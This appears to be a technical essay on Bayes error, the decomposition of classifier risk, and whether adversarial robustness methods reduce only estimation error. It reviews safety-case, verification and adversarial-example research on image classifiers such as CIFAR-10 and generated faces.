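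This result shows only that the Vision Transformer nearly always gives the majority answer to an easy two-way question. If labels are drawn in proportion to the annotators' votes, a classifier's expected error on a picture is the share of annotators who disagree with it, which is smallest when the classifier sides with the majority. A network therefore reaches the estimated Bayes error exactly when it agrees with the majority on every picture that is not tied. The result does not show how well the network separates dogs from horses, because both fall into the same group in all four splits.

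For the original labels, the network's performance is better evidence about the Bayes error than the annotators' performance. The network misclassified 5 of 10,000 test images, or 0.05 per cent, when separating animals from everything else. If the test set is a fair sample, the network's true error is probably below 0.12 per cent, and the Bayes error cannot exceed that true error. The network and the annotators were given the same 32 by 32 pixel images, so those images contain enough information to recover nearly all of the original labels, and much of the hesitation in CIFAR-10H came from the annotators. These methods cannot show whether the remaining 0.05 per cent is Bayes error. If the FeeBee scores above are average violations in units of error rate, as in the 2026 version of the test, the score of isotonic calibration on CIFAR-10 is six times the network's test error.

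Fashion-MNIST leaves some room for improvement. Ishida and colleagues estimated a Bayes error of 3.48 per cent for separating upper-body garments and dresses from everything else. A ResNet-18, a fairly small standard network, had an error of 3.85 per cent against labels sampled in proportion to the annotators' votes. The gap of 0.37 points can come only from images where the network's prediction differs from the annotators' majority label. There would be about 37 such images among the 10,000 if the annotators had been unanimous on all of them, and about 187 if they had split 60 to 40 on each.

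The 3.48 per cent surely includes plain mistakes. The annotators were paid 6 or 8 cents for ten pictures. Ishida and colleagues discarded batches finished within 30 seconds, but this catches only the most obvious carelessness, and half of the retained batches took 78 seconds or less. The figure is a Bayes error for the recorded labels, and the Bayes error for the intended task could be well below it.

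The question is not well posed for ImageNet, a much larger collection long used to compare image networks, because the Bayes error is defined for one label per input. Several re-examinations of ImageNet's labels, including *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) by Lucas Beyer and co-authors, found that many of its pictures could properly carry more than one label, and Ishida and colleagues left it out for this reason. For example, if pictures of a desk with a lamp on it are labelled "desk" half of the time and "lamp" the other half, the Bayes error on them is 50 per cent, although both labels are correct. Counting any correct label as right removes this error, but the lowest attainable error is then no longer the Bayes error of the single-label task.

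No classifier's true error rate can be below the Bayes error, so a measured error rate below a Bayes error estimate must have another explanation. It can happen by chance. *ProbabilityBench* notes that accuracy on sampled labels can exceed the Bayes accuracy. With 500 test labels and a Bayes error of 10 per cent, the Bayes classifier has a measured error rate below 8.7 per cent about one time in six. The network may also have learned from the test data. Ushio and colleagues suggest using Bayes error estimates to detect this, though on CIFAR-10 error rates fell below the estimate mainly for another reason. If the discrepancy remains with a larger test set and new images, the most likely explanation is that the estimate is too high because the labellers were less certain than the inputs required.

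## The argument that robustness methods reduce only estimation error

Engineers who build a critical system, such as the object recognition of a driverless car, often have to write a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that the system is safe enough for a particular use. In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Zhao, Banks and colleagues drafted a safety case for neural network classifiers. Their draft supplies most of the premises for the claim that robustness methods can reduce only estimation error.

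Zhao and colleagues measure safety by the probability that the network misclassifies the next input it receives in operation. Nobody attacks the network in this setting, so the measure is the risk on ordinary inputs, weighted by how often each input occurs in use. Showing by testing alone that this probability is below one in 10,000, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. They therefore also want to count careful development as evidence of safety, and they split the risk into three parts to show which stage of development affects each part.

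Developers estimate the Bayes error, at least implicitly, when they decide whether the task needs a network and when they collect the data. They minimise the approximation error by choosing the architecture when they construct the model. Training then reduces the estimation error. Zhao and colleagues call only the approximation and estimation errors reducible, and describe the ultimate goal as bringing both to zero. They compare this goal to "possible perfection" in conventional software, where an assessor has some confidence that a program contains no faults. As support they cite a proof that gradient descent finds global minima for deep networks. But reaching a global minimum of the training loss removes only the optimisation error on the training set. The sample may still be unrepresentative, so the estimation error need not be zero.

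Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, repeat the split almost word for word, with one important change. They explain that training cannot reduce the Bayes error but that developers can reduce it when they collect and prepare data, so the goal becomes reducing all three errors to zero. They are less hopeful about reaching it, because they consider failures of machine learning models "too easy to find" for a perfect model to seem likely.

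The change agrees with the earlier examples of better cameras and additional annotators, but its effect depends on which data the developers improve. The failure probability is defined over the inputs the network receives in operation. If developers correct only the training labels, the distribution in operation and its Bayes error stay the same. The network may learn better from the corrected labels, which lowers the estimation error.

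Neither paper claims that robustness methods reduce only estimation error. Xiaowei Huang, who co-wrote both, comes close to one of the argument's premises in his lecture slides, *Towards Certification of Deep Learning* (Huang, 2022). He lists adversarial training, which trains a network on the worst altered inputs that an attack can find, among the ways to improve "the machine learning training process or the trained machine learning model". The publisher's description of *Machine Learning Safety*, a textbook by Huang, Jin and Ruan, also mentions improving models in the training process. The full argument is a reconstruction from these sources, none of which states its conclusion.

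### A ground truth that leaves no room for Bayes error

Both papers define the error in a way that conflicts with their own split. They assume a ground-truth function $g$ that gives every input $x$ one correct label, and a probability $Op(x)$ that $x$ is the next input. (They write $f$ for this function.) The error of a network $\hat f$ is then

$$G(\hat f) = \sum_x Op(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{\hat f(x) \neq g(x)\},$$

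where the indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the network's output differs from the correct label and 0 otherwise.

The function $g$ is itself a classifier, and its error under this definition is zero. The Bayes error is therefore zero, and the third part of the split vanishes. Yet both papers describe the Bayes error as non-zero when one person labels an image $y_1$ and another labels it $y_2$. There they call the ground truth a "true distribution", although they had defined it as a function.

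Treating the label as random fixes the problem. The probability that $\hat f$ is wrong at $x$, which is $1 - P(y = \hat f(x) \mid x)$, then replaces the indicator, and the sum becomes the ordinary risk $R(\hat f)$. Both papers also include the training set in their symbol for the Bayes error, although under the standard definition the Bayes error does not depend on the particular training sample.

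A vehicle's network receives only an image, and a dark image, like the blurred pictures of cats and dogs, may not be enough to determine whether the object ahead is a pedestrian. This is a reason against keeping the deterministic function, which a safety engineer could prefer because the object either is a pedestrian or is not.

### The premises

With random labels, the argument is short:

1. The joint distribution of inputs and labels determines the Bayes error.
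2. The distribution and the architecture together determine the approximation error.
3. Robustness methods change only the weights of the network.
4. Robustness methods can therefore reduce only the estimation error.

The first two statements are true by definition. The third is a factual claim about methods, and it holds for adversarial training and for certified training, which minimises a provable upper bound on the worst loss in the perturbation ball.

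The argument does not hold for every published defence. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) covers defences that transform the input, reduce its number of dimensions or transform the network's activations. Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. The rounding and the network together form a new classifier of the original image, which must assign the same class to any two images that round to the same values. This changes the set of available functions, so the approximation error can change. The Bayes error of the original images stays the same, because the rounding is part of the classifier.

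Huang also lists outlier detection and randomisation alongside adversarial training. An outlier detector can decline to classify an input, but the 0-1 loss assumes that every input receives a class. The argument therefore covers methods that only retrain a fixed architecture, and anyone defending the general claim would have to exclude the others.

Even for retraining, the conclusion is only about what a method can reduce, and the method may fail to reduce it. It is also unclear so far which error rate the conclusion concerns, because the safety case splits the failure probability on ordinary inputs, while robustness methods aim to lower the error under attack.

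### The same split under attack

In symbols, the robust risk of a classifier $f$ at radius $r$ is

$$R_r(f) = P\big(\text{some } x' \in B_r(x) \text{ has } f(x') \neq y\big),$$

where $B_r(x)$ is again the perturbation ball around $x$. Since the ball contains $x$ itself, the robust risk of a classifier is never lower than its ordinary risk.

Let $R_r^*$ be the lowest robust risk that any classifier can reach, the robust Bayes error, and let $R_{r,F}$ be the lowest within the architecture $F$. Subtracting and adding these two numbers gives

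$$R_r(\hat f) = \underbrace{R_r(\hat f) - R_{r,F}}_{\text{robust estimation error}} + \underbrace{R_{r,F} - R_r^*}_{\text{robust approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_r^*}_{\text{robust Bayes error}}.$$

The robust Bayes error depends on the radius as well as the distribution, and it is at least as large as the ordinary Bayes error. *Universal Lower-Bounds on Classification Error under Adversarial Attacks and Random Corruption* (2020) derives formulas and bounds for the robust Bayes error that apply to every classifier.

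The four inputs from the first section show how much the parts can change. Their probabilities of label 1 are 0.9, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.1, and the architecture allows one threshold. Suppose an attacker may move any input one place along the row. The attacker gains nothing if a rule gives every place within reach the same label, but if the labels differ, the attacker can always move the input to a place where the rule's label is wrong, because there are only two classes.

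| Rule | Risk on ordinary inputs | Right at first, wrong after the attack | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Best threshold rule for ordinary inputs (1, 1, 1, 0) | 0.275 | 0.45 | 0.725 |
| Learned rule (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.325 | 0.425 | 0.75 |
| Always 1 (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.475 | 0 | 0.475 |

The rule that always answers 1 has the lowest robust risk of all sixteen possible rules, so the robust Bayes error is that rule's robust risk, 0.475. The architecture includes this rule, because a threshold can lie beyond the end of the row, so the robust approximation error is zero. The learned rule has a robust estimation error of 0.275, whereas its estimation error on ordinary inputs was 0.05.

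Suppose that a robustness method works perfectly here and replaces the learned rule with the constant one. The robust estimation error falls from 0.275 to zero, but the estimation error on ordinary inputs rises from 0.05 to 0.2, because the constant rule is worse than the best threshold rule when nobody attacks. The claim that robustness methods reduce only estimation error is therefore true in this case for the robust parts of the error but not for the ordinary parts.

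### What follows from the definitions

If the distribution, the architecture and the radius stay fixed, training can reduce only the estimation error. This follows from the definitions, for both the ordinary risk and the robust risk. It is true of any way of setting the weights, including training for longer or on more examples, so we can't use it to learn anything specific to robustness methods, or how much of a network's robust risk they could remove.

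The definitions do not guarantee that the best network of an architecture has no adversarial examples, although it is easy to read the sentence as saying that they exist only because of estimation error. In the table, the best threshold rule for ordinary inputs has no ordinary estimation error, yet the attacker turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability 0.45. That probability is slightly lower for the learned rule, which is worse on ordinary inputs.

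A step along the row changes the most probable label, whereas an imperceptible change to a photograph does not change what it shows. However, a classifier with no error on ordinary inputs can have adversarial examples even when the classes lie far apart. Suppose half of all inputs lie at 0 and belong to class 0, and the other half lie at 10 and belong to class 1. A threshold at 0.5 classifies every input correctly, so it has neither Bayes error nor estimation error on ordinary inputs. But an attacker who can move inputs by up to 1 can move an input from 0 to 0.6 and change the answer. A threshold at 5 also has an ordinary risk of zero, and it has no adversarial examples within that radius. The two rules differ only between 0.5 and 5, where ordinary inputs never occur.

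An attacker can also exploit errors from other sources. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* proves a theorem about strings of $n$ bits, all equally likely. An altered string counts as a mistake if the classifier's answer differs from the correct label for the altered string. For any classification problem and any classifier that errs on 1 per cent of strings, an attacker can raise the error to 50 per cent by changing at most about $1.17\sqrt{n}$ bits when $n$ is large. For 10,000 bits this is about 117, or 1.2 per cent of the string. The theorem applies whether the initial 1 per cent is estimation error or approximation error, so better training would not help if the architecture could not get below 1 per cent.

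The geometry of long bit strings is also part of the cause. A set containing only 1 per cent of the strings still lies within a short distance of half of them. An attacker needs the classifier to make some initial mistakes, since otherwise there would be no misclassified string to move to, but those mistakes do so much damage only because $n$ is large. Photographs are far from uniformly distributed, so the theorem gives no figure for them.

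Zhang and Evans (2021) defined a measure of label uncertainty and found that the inputs state-of-the-art models misclassify tend to have much higher label uncertainty than randomly chosen inputs. This suggests that ambiguous inputs contribute to the errors, but it does not rule out estimation error, since a network may also learn ambiguous inputs badly.

A further claim is that removing estimation error would remove adversarial examples. The threshold at 0.5 is a counterexample for ordinary estimation error. For robust estimation error, the claim depends on the remaining parts of the robust risk, which are the robust Bayes error and the robust approximation error. If both are zero, as they are for the inputs at 0 and 10, a network without robust estimation error has zero robust risk, and an attacker almost never succeeds.

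Otherwise adversarial examples can persist even in the best possible classifier. Suppose six equally likely inputs in a row have the deterministic labels 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and the attacker can again move an input by one place. The rule that switches from 1 to 0 in the middle classifies every unperturbed input correctly, but the attacker still succeeds on the third and fourth inputs. The rule's robust risk is therefore one third, all of it from adversarial examples, and training cannot lower it because no other rule has a lower robust risk.

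Whether photographs resemble the six inputs or the two distant ones is an empirical question. Zhang and Evans call the existence of a robust classifier for a given task a fundamental question of the field, and they argue that nobody can answer it from the distribution of inputs without the labels.

### A bound on failures from verified balls

Zhao and colleagues (2020) also use robustness in their safety case through formal verification, which proves mathematically that a network's output stays the same throughout a ball around an input. Verification does not change any weights, so it reduces none of the three errors, but it gives an assessor a reason to believe that their total is small.

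Their illustration has inputs on a line. Around each of several known inputs, a verifier has proved that the output is constant within a distance $d$. If every point on the line is equally likely to be the next input, and $\epsilon$ is the fraction of the line that the verified intervals leave uncovered, they conclude that

$$G(\hat f) \le \epsilon.$$

The inequality gives an upper bound, although they call it a lower bound. Suppose the line has length 10 and a verifier has verified five separate intervals of length 1.8 each. The intervals cover 9 units, so $\epsilon = 0.1$. If the network is right throughout the intervals, it can fail only in the gaps, so its failure probability is at most 10 per cent.

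Zhao and colleagues say the bound assumes that the verifier has no faults and that every neighbour within the distance $d$ of the known input has the same true label as that input. If a class boundary runs through one interval, 0.3 units from its end, the network is wrong on those 0.3 units and the failure probability can reach 13 per cent.

The list omits a third assumption, that the network classifies the known inputs correctly. Verification proves only that the output is constant over an interval. If the network mislabels one of the five known inputs, it mislabels the entire interval around it, and the failure probability lies between 18 and 28 per cent. If a network gives every input the same label, the verifier could cover the whole line, so that $\epsilon = 0$, however often that label is wrong.

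Random labels weaken the bound further. The risk cannot be below the Bayes error, so the inequality can hold only if the Bayes error is at most $\epsilon$. Assuming a shared true label in effect sets the Bayes error to zero inside the verified intervals, although the same paper allows for images that people label differently. If 5 per cent of the labels inside the intervals differ from the network's answer, the bound becomes $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.05$, or 14.5 per cent.

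An assessor who doubts the assumptions can still use the bound. Zhao and colleagues express the remaining confidence as a probability $\theta$ that the bound holds, then update it with the record of failure-free operation. They assume the worst prior distribution consistent with $\theta$ and $\epsilon$, so that the assessor does not claim more than the evidence supports. But no calculation supplies $\theta$, and they describe justifying it rigorously as an open challenge for which they may have to rely on expert judgement.

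The main practical obstacle is coverage. In one dimension, a few intervals can cover most of the line. For small colour photographs with 3,072 values between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 8/255 occupies at most $(16/255)^{3072}$ of the space, and verified balls around all 60,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 would cover about $10^{-3689}$ of it. Photographs are not spread evenly over the space, so the relevant fraction is the probability that a new picture falls inside a verified ball. That is also close to zero, because a new picture is almost never within 8/255 of an old one in every colour value unless it is a near-duplicate. This would make $\epsilon$ practically 1 and the bound worthless.

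### Robustness to the true label

The next year, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), a largely overlapping group, added the missing condition. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* counts robustness towards reliability only if the network's stable prediction is also the true label, a property called astuteness. For example, a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input is perfectly robust but unreliable.

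They divide the input space into small cells, each with one true label. For cell $i$, let $Op_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in it and $\lambda_i$ the probability that the network misclassifies an input drawn from it. The failure probability is

$$\lambda = \sum_i Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

If three cells have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the network errs on 0, 2 and 10 per cent of the inputs in them, respectively, then $\lambda$ is 2.6 per cent.

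Each cell can have a single true label only if inputs of different classes lie some distance apart. The paper relies on r-separation, the property that such inputs are at least $2r$ apart, which an earlier study reported for several image collections. The distance measured in a sample tends to be too large, because adding examples can reduce the smallest distance between differently labelled inputs but never increase it. If the same input can carry two labels, the distance is zero, so the method, like the earlier bound, assumes that there is no Bayes error.

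The shared-label assumption is common in software testing for neural networks, where it is hard to tell whether an output is correct when no person has labelled the input. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls relying on an input's closeness to a correctly labelled one a "pragmatic compromise", since the real standard is human perception.

$\lambda$ uses robustness but differs from the robust risk because it averages over random points in a cell, whereas an attacker looks for the worst point. If the network is wrong on one millionth of a cell, that cell adds almost nothing to $\lambda$, but an attacker who can reach that part succeeds every time.

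| Data | Test error | Average share of a cell or ball that the network misclassifies | Estimated failure probability $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a square, from a Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Artificial points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Artificial points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

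Zhao and colleagues (2021) assume that their data are a random sample of the inputs in operation. The test error should then estimate the same quantity as $\lambda$, but for the sparse artificial data it is almost ten times as large. They attribute the low values of $\lambda$ to the networks' robustness. A likelier cause, at least in part, is how they treat cells without any labelled example. They take the majority of the network's predictions in such a cell as its true label, so they can never count the network as wrong on most of the cell. This would hide the most errors where examples are sparse, which fits the results for the dense data, where the test error is only 1.5 times $\lambda$. They concede that labelling cells this way is a strong assumption if the network fails badly in some regions.

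Their upper confidence limits also seem too low. For the Siemens data the limit is 0.004899, which equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance of 0.000004. Their formula uses the square root of the variance, which would give about 0.0088. If the column lists standard deviations instead of variances, the printed limit is consistent with the formula.

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so for photographs Zhao and colleagues compress each picture to 8 or 16 numbers. They then select the most probable cells in the compressed space and test random points in balls around pictures from those cells. On CIFAR-10 this gives a failure probability of 23 per cent, compared with a test error of 8.5 per cent. The failure probability includes pictures with random noise added, so it reflects the failure rate in operation only if such noise is as common in operation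 as the method assumes.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), a longer version of the work, keeps the requirement of robustness to the true label. It also derives the network's tolerable failure probability by analyzing how failures spread through the whole system, and counts only misclassifications that matter for safety.

The 2021 paper sums up its approach as reliability equals generalisability times robustness, and Huang repeats the equation in his slides. A version of this equation is exact under attack. The probability of a right answer equals the probability of being right before the attack times the probability that a right answer survives it. For the learned rule on the four inputs, this is $0.675 \times 0.37 = 0.25$. For the rule that always answers 1, it is $0.525 \times 1 = 0.525$. The constant rule is right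 less often before the attack but more often under it, because an attacker cannot change its answers.

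## Whether the most accurate classifier can be fooled

If adversarial examples came only from estimation error, a classifier without estimation error would have none. The Bayes classifier lets us test this because it has no estimation or approximation error on ordinary inputs. An attacker could fool it on the rows of four and six inputs, but those are very different from photographs.

The Bayes classifier outputs the most probable class wherever inputs can occur. To change its answer, an attacker must move the input to a point where another class is at least as probable, or to a point where ordinary inputs never occur. Outputs at points where inputs never occur don't affect ordinary risk, so there can be many Bayes classifiers, some easy to fool and some not, like the thresholds at 0.5 and 5 in the previous section. The Bayes classifier is essentially unique when inputs can occur anywhere,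 as with bell curves.

### Generated faces with a known Bayes classifier

Nobody can compute the Bayes classifier for real photographs, so Richardson and Weiss (2020), in *A Bayes-Optimal View on Adversarial Examples*, generated pictures from distributions they knew. They split pictures from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and from the MNIST digits into two classes, such as smiling and not smiling, and fitted a mixture of factor analysers to each class. This model is a mixture of Gaussians, each spread widely along a few directions (ten for faces, six for digits) and narrowly along all the others. They then drew new training and test pictures from the fitted models.

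The generated pictures are somewhat blurred but recognisable. Since the formulas for both densities are known, the Bayes classifier can simply choose the class with the higher density. Its accuracy was close to 100 per cent on all 15 datasets (12 of faces and 3 of digits), so the Bayes error on ordinary inputs was practically zero.

Whether small changes can fool this classifier depends on how thin the clouds are. Suppose first that all clouds have the same small standard deviation $\sigma$ in their thin directions and are stretched by the same amounts. Each cloud then lies close to a flat surface. Let $d$ be the smallest distance between a surface of one class and a surface of the other. Richardson and Weiss proved that, as $\sigma$ goes to zero, no change smaller than $d/2$ alters the Bayes classifier's decision for almost every input. In this limit, the classifier chooses the class with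 the nearest surface. An input of class 1 lies almost on its own surface and at least $d$ from any surface of class 2. A change of size $\|\delta\|$ alters each distance by at most $\|\delta\|$, so the class 1 surface remains nearer while $\|\delta\| < d/2$. This argument holds in any number of dimensions, so high dimension alone does not make a Bayes classifier easy to fool.

The result is different if one class is much thinner than the other. In one dimension, suppose both classes are centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 0.01 for class 1 and 0.5 for class 2. Class 1 is more probable only within 0.028 of the centre, so an attacker never needs to move a correctly classified class 1 input further than that. Richardson and Weiss proved that this distance goes to zero as the thinner class gets thinner.

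Each dataset has two versions. In the symmetric version, every cloud has a standard deviation of 0.01 in its thin directions. In the asymmetric version, each class also has one broad cloud with a standard deviation of 0.5. The size of a change is its $\ell_2$ norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers in a picture. For faces, changes with a mean norm below 1.5 were almost invisible, while changes of about 3 visibly altered the picture.

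The average change needed to fool the Bayes classifier for male and female faces was 3.3 in the symmetric version and 0.9 in the asymmetric one. For smiling faces, it was 3.1 and 0.8. The asymmetric datasets are counterexamples to the claim because an almost invisible change fools a classifier that has no estimation error.

Richardson and Weiss then trained a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, and support vector machines (SVMs) on the symmetric datasets, where the Bayes classifier is robust. Training an SVM places the boundary as far as possible from the training examples. A linear SVM has a flat boundary, and an SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel can have a curved one. The table gives the mean $\ell_2$ size of the change that fooled each classifier.

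| Dataset (symmetric) | Bayes classifier | Convolutional network | Linear SVM | RBF SVM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 3.14 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 2.23 |
| Eyeglasses | 3.89 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 2.39 |
| Heavy makeup | 3.07 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 2.36 |
| Digits 0 and 6 | 2.98 | 1.84 | 1.09 | 2.69 |
| Digits 4 and 5 | 3.16 | 2.22 | 1.02 | 2.83 |

The network was easier to fool than the Bayes classifier on all 15 datasets. Making it wider or deeper did not make it more robust, and neither did training it on up to a million images. The data were sufficient to learn a much more robust rule, since the RBF SVM learned one from the same data.

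Richardson and Weiss attribute the network's vulnerability to suboptimal learning. Their explanation supports the claim only if "estimation error" means robust estimation error, because the network had almost no error on ordinary inputs. On the smiling faces, the network classified 100 per cent of the test pictures correctly and the RBF SVM 96 per cent, yet the RBF SVM was much harder to fool.

Part of the network's weakness could also be robust approximation error, if no choice of weights makes it both as accurate and as robust as the Bayes classifier. Richardson and Weiss tried TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Only one TRADES setting produced a robust network, and that network was significantly less accurate than the Bayes classifier. The architecture can therefore represent a more robust classifier than the one ordinary training finds, but the experiment does not show that it can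 represent one as accurate and robust as the Bayes classifier.

### Accurate rules that are easy to fool

A classifier can be almost perfect on ordinary inputs and still be far less robust than the Bayes classifier. For example, suppose each input consists of 10,000 numbers. The two classes are equally common, their averages differ by 0.06 in every number, and each number has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The distance between the class averages is $0.06 \times \sqrt{10{,}000} = 6$. The Bayes classifier uses all the numbers, and its boundary is 3 away from each average.

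A rule that adds up only the first four numbers is wrong about once in a billion ordinary inputs, so its ordinary estimation error is negligible. But an attacker can fool it by changing each of the four numbers by slightly more than 0.03. That is a distance of about 0.06, a fiftieth of what is needed to fool the Bayes classifier. The two rules would almost always give the same answer on ordinary test data.

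The example also shows that robustness depends on how one measures distance. Changing every number by 8/255, or about 0.031, gives a total change with an $\ell_2$ norm of 3.1, which is enough to fool the Bayes classifier on almost every input. A classifier that withstands $\ell_2$ changes of nearly 3 may therefore fail at the usual $\ell_\infty$ radius of 8/255. The results for the generated faces concern only the $\ell_2$ norm.

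In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which most inputs are close to a misclassified point even when the error rate is very low. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with one class on the sphere of radius 1 and the other on the sphere of radius 1.3. The Bayes error is zero because an input's distance from the centre determines its class. A rule that switches classes at a distance of 1.15 also withstands every $\ell_2$ change smaller than 0.15, so the robust Bayes error for such changes is zero too.

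A network with two hidden layers, trained on 50 million points, made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a search that moved test points along their own sphere, which never changes the true class, did find mistakes. On the inner sphere, the nearest mistake the search found was on average only 0.18 from the test point, whereas the closest two among 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

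Gilmer and colleagues proved a limit on how far away the mistakes can be. Let $\mu$ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and let $D$ be the average distance from a random point on it to the nearest mistake. In $n$ dimensions, for large $n$, $D$ is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)$ is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with probability $\mu$. For a 1 per cent error rate it is 2.33, so with $n = 500$ the average distance is at most about 0.10.

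The formula comes from the geometry of the sphere. For a given error rate, the mistakes are farthest from the other points when they form a single cap around one pole. But each coordinate of a random point on the sphere has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{500}$, or 0.045, so nearly all points lie close to the equator. A cap that contains 1 per cent of the sphere therefore has to reach down to a height of about 0.10 above the equator.

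A classifier would have to lower its error rate from 1 per cent to about 1.6 in a million to raise the distance from 0.10 to 0.21. At an error rate of one in ten million, the limit is 0.23, not much above the network's 0.18. Networks of very different sizes also came close to the limit, so on this task only a large reduction in ordinary error can make them much more robust.

The claim holds on the spheres, because a classifier that makes no errors there has no adversarial examples for the search to find. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid described by 500 coefficients, and it learned a perfect rule when given unlimited training examples. When trained on a million examples, it made no mistakes on 20 million test points but still had adversarial examples. Most of its coefficients were outside the range that a perfect rule requires (325 of the 500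 according to the paper's text, 394 according to a figure caption). In another run, they started from a perfect rule and continued training. Adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps, although the average test loss kept falling.

The limit is much less restrictive for handwritten digits. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of hypothetical mistakes that covers 1 per cent of MNIST pictures, and the average distance from a picture to the nearest of these mistakes is 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7 per cent error rate, the average distance to the nearest mistake was 1.3. The geometry of the digits would therefore allow a network with a similar error rate to be about five times as robust by this measure.

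### Distributions with a fragile Bayes classifier

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019), which introduced TRADES, gives a short counterexample to the claim. An input $x$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The label is 0 on the first interval of length $r$, 1 on the second, 0 on the third and so on. The attacker can move $x$ by up to $r$.

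With $r = 0.1$ there are ten intervals. The Bayes classifier reproduces the labels exactly, so its ordinary risk is zero. An input at 0.03 has label 0, but an attacker can move it to 0.12, where the classifier predicts 1. An attacker can change the prediction in this way at every point except a few endpoints, because an interval with the other label is always within 0.1. The robust risk of the Bayes classifier is therefore 100 per cent. A classifier that always predicts 1 has an ordinary risk and a robust risk of 50 per cent, which Zhang and colleagues list as the lowest possible robust risk.

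*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a distribution that looks more like a real classification problem. The label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. One strong feature, $x_1$, equals $y$ with probability 0.95 and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each following a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature predicts the label hardly better than a coin toss. But the average of the weak features has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.87 per cent of the time.

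An attacker who can change every feature by $2\eta = 0.06$ can shift the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The weak features then look exactly like those of the opposite class, and the sign of their average is correct only 0.13 per cent of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, since 0.06 is small compared with the gap between $-1$ and $+1$.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that every accurate classifier has this weakness. If a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its accuracy under this attack is at most

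$$\frac{0.95}{0.05}\,\delta = 19\,\delta.$$

The attack leaves $x_1$ correct in 95 per cent of cases but changes the weak features to match the other class. In those cases, the attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class whose strong feature, $x_1$, is wrong. Such inputs make up only 5 per cent of ordinary cases. A classifier that follows $x_1$ on them therefore gains up to 95 points of accuracy under attack and loses up to 5 points without an attack. The bound comes from this ratio of 19 to 1.

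A classifier with 99 per cent ordinary accuracy is therefore right at most 19 per cent of the time under attack. For the numbers above, the Bayes classifier has an ordinary risk of about 0.05 per cent, so its accuracy under attack is at most about 1 per cent. A rule that uses only $x_1$ is right 95 per cent of the time with or without an attack. More data would not help, because the Bayes classifier is already defined by the true distribution.

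Arguably, neither attack makes the Bayes classifier err. In the interval example, the point at 0.12 has true label 1, which the classifier predicts. The attack counts as successful only because robust risk uses the label of the original input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* instead uses the true label of the altered input, and under that definition the Bayes classifier makes no mistakes in the interval example at any radius.

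The objection seems right for the intervals, where the attacker changes what the classifier should detect. The case of Tsipras and colleagues is harder. If the strong feature stands for an animal's visible shape and the weak ones for faint pixel patterns, a person would say the altered picture still shows the same animal. But under the original distribution, it more probably belongs to the other class. A definition that keeps the original label gives the altered picture the same label as the person would.

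### Useful features that people cannot see

Photographs would resemble this construction if they contained faint patterns that predict the label and that an attacker can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) tries to show that photographs do contain such patterns. For two classes labelled $+1$ and $-1$, the paper defines a feature as any function $f$ from inputs to numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if the average of $y f(x)$ is positive, where $y$ is the label of input $x$. A useful feature is robust if that average stays positive when an attacker changes each input, within the permitted radius, to make $y f(x)$ as small as possible.

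In their first experiment they tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture they took another at random and altered it until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network produced nearly the same values for both. They gave the altered picture the first picture's label. Its remaining features came from the random picture and so carried no information about that label. As a control they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network. They then trained new networks on the altered pictures in the ordinary way and tested them on unmodified pictures, with and without an attack.

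| Training pictures and method | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ radius 0.25 | Accuracy under attack, $\ell_2$ radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, ordinary training | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Original pictures, adversarial training | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Robust features kept, ordinary training | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Control, ordinary training | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

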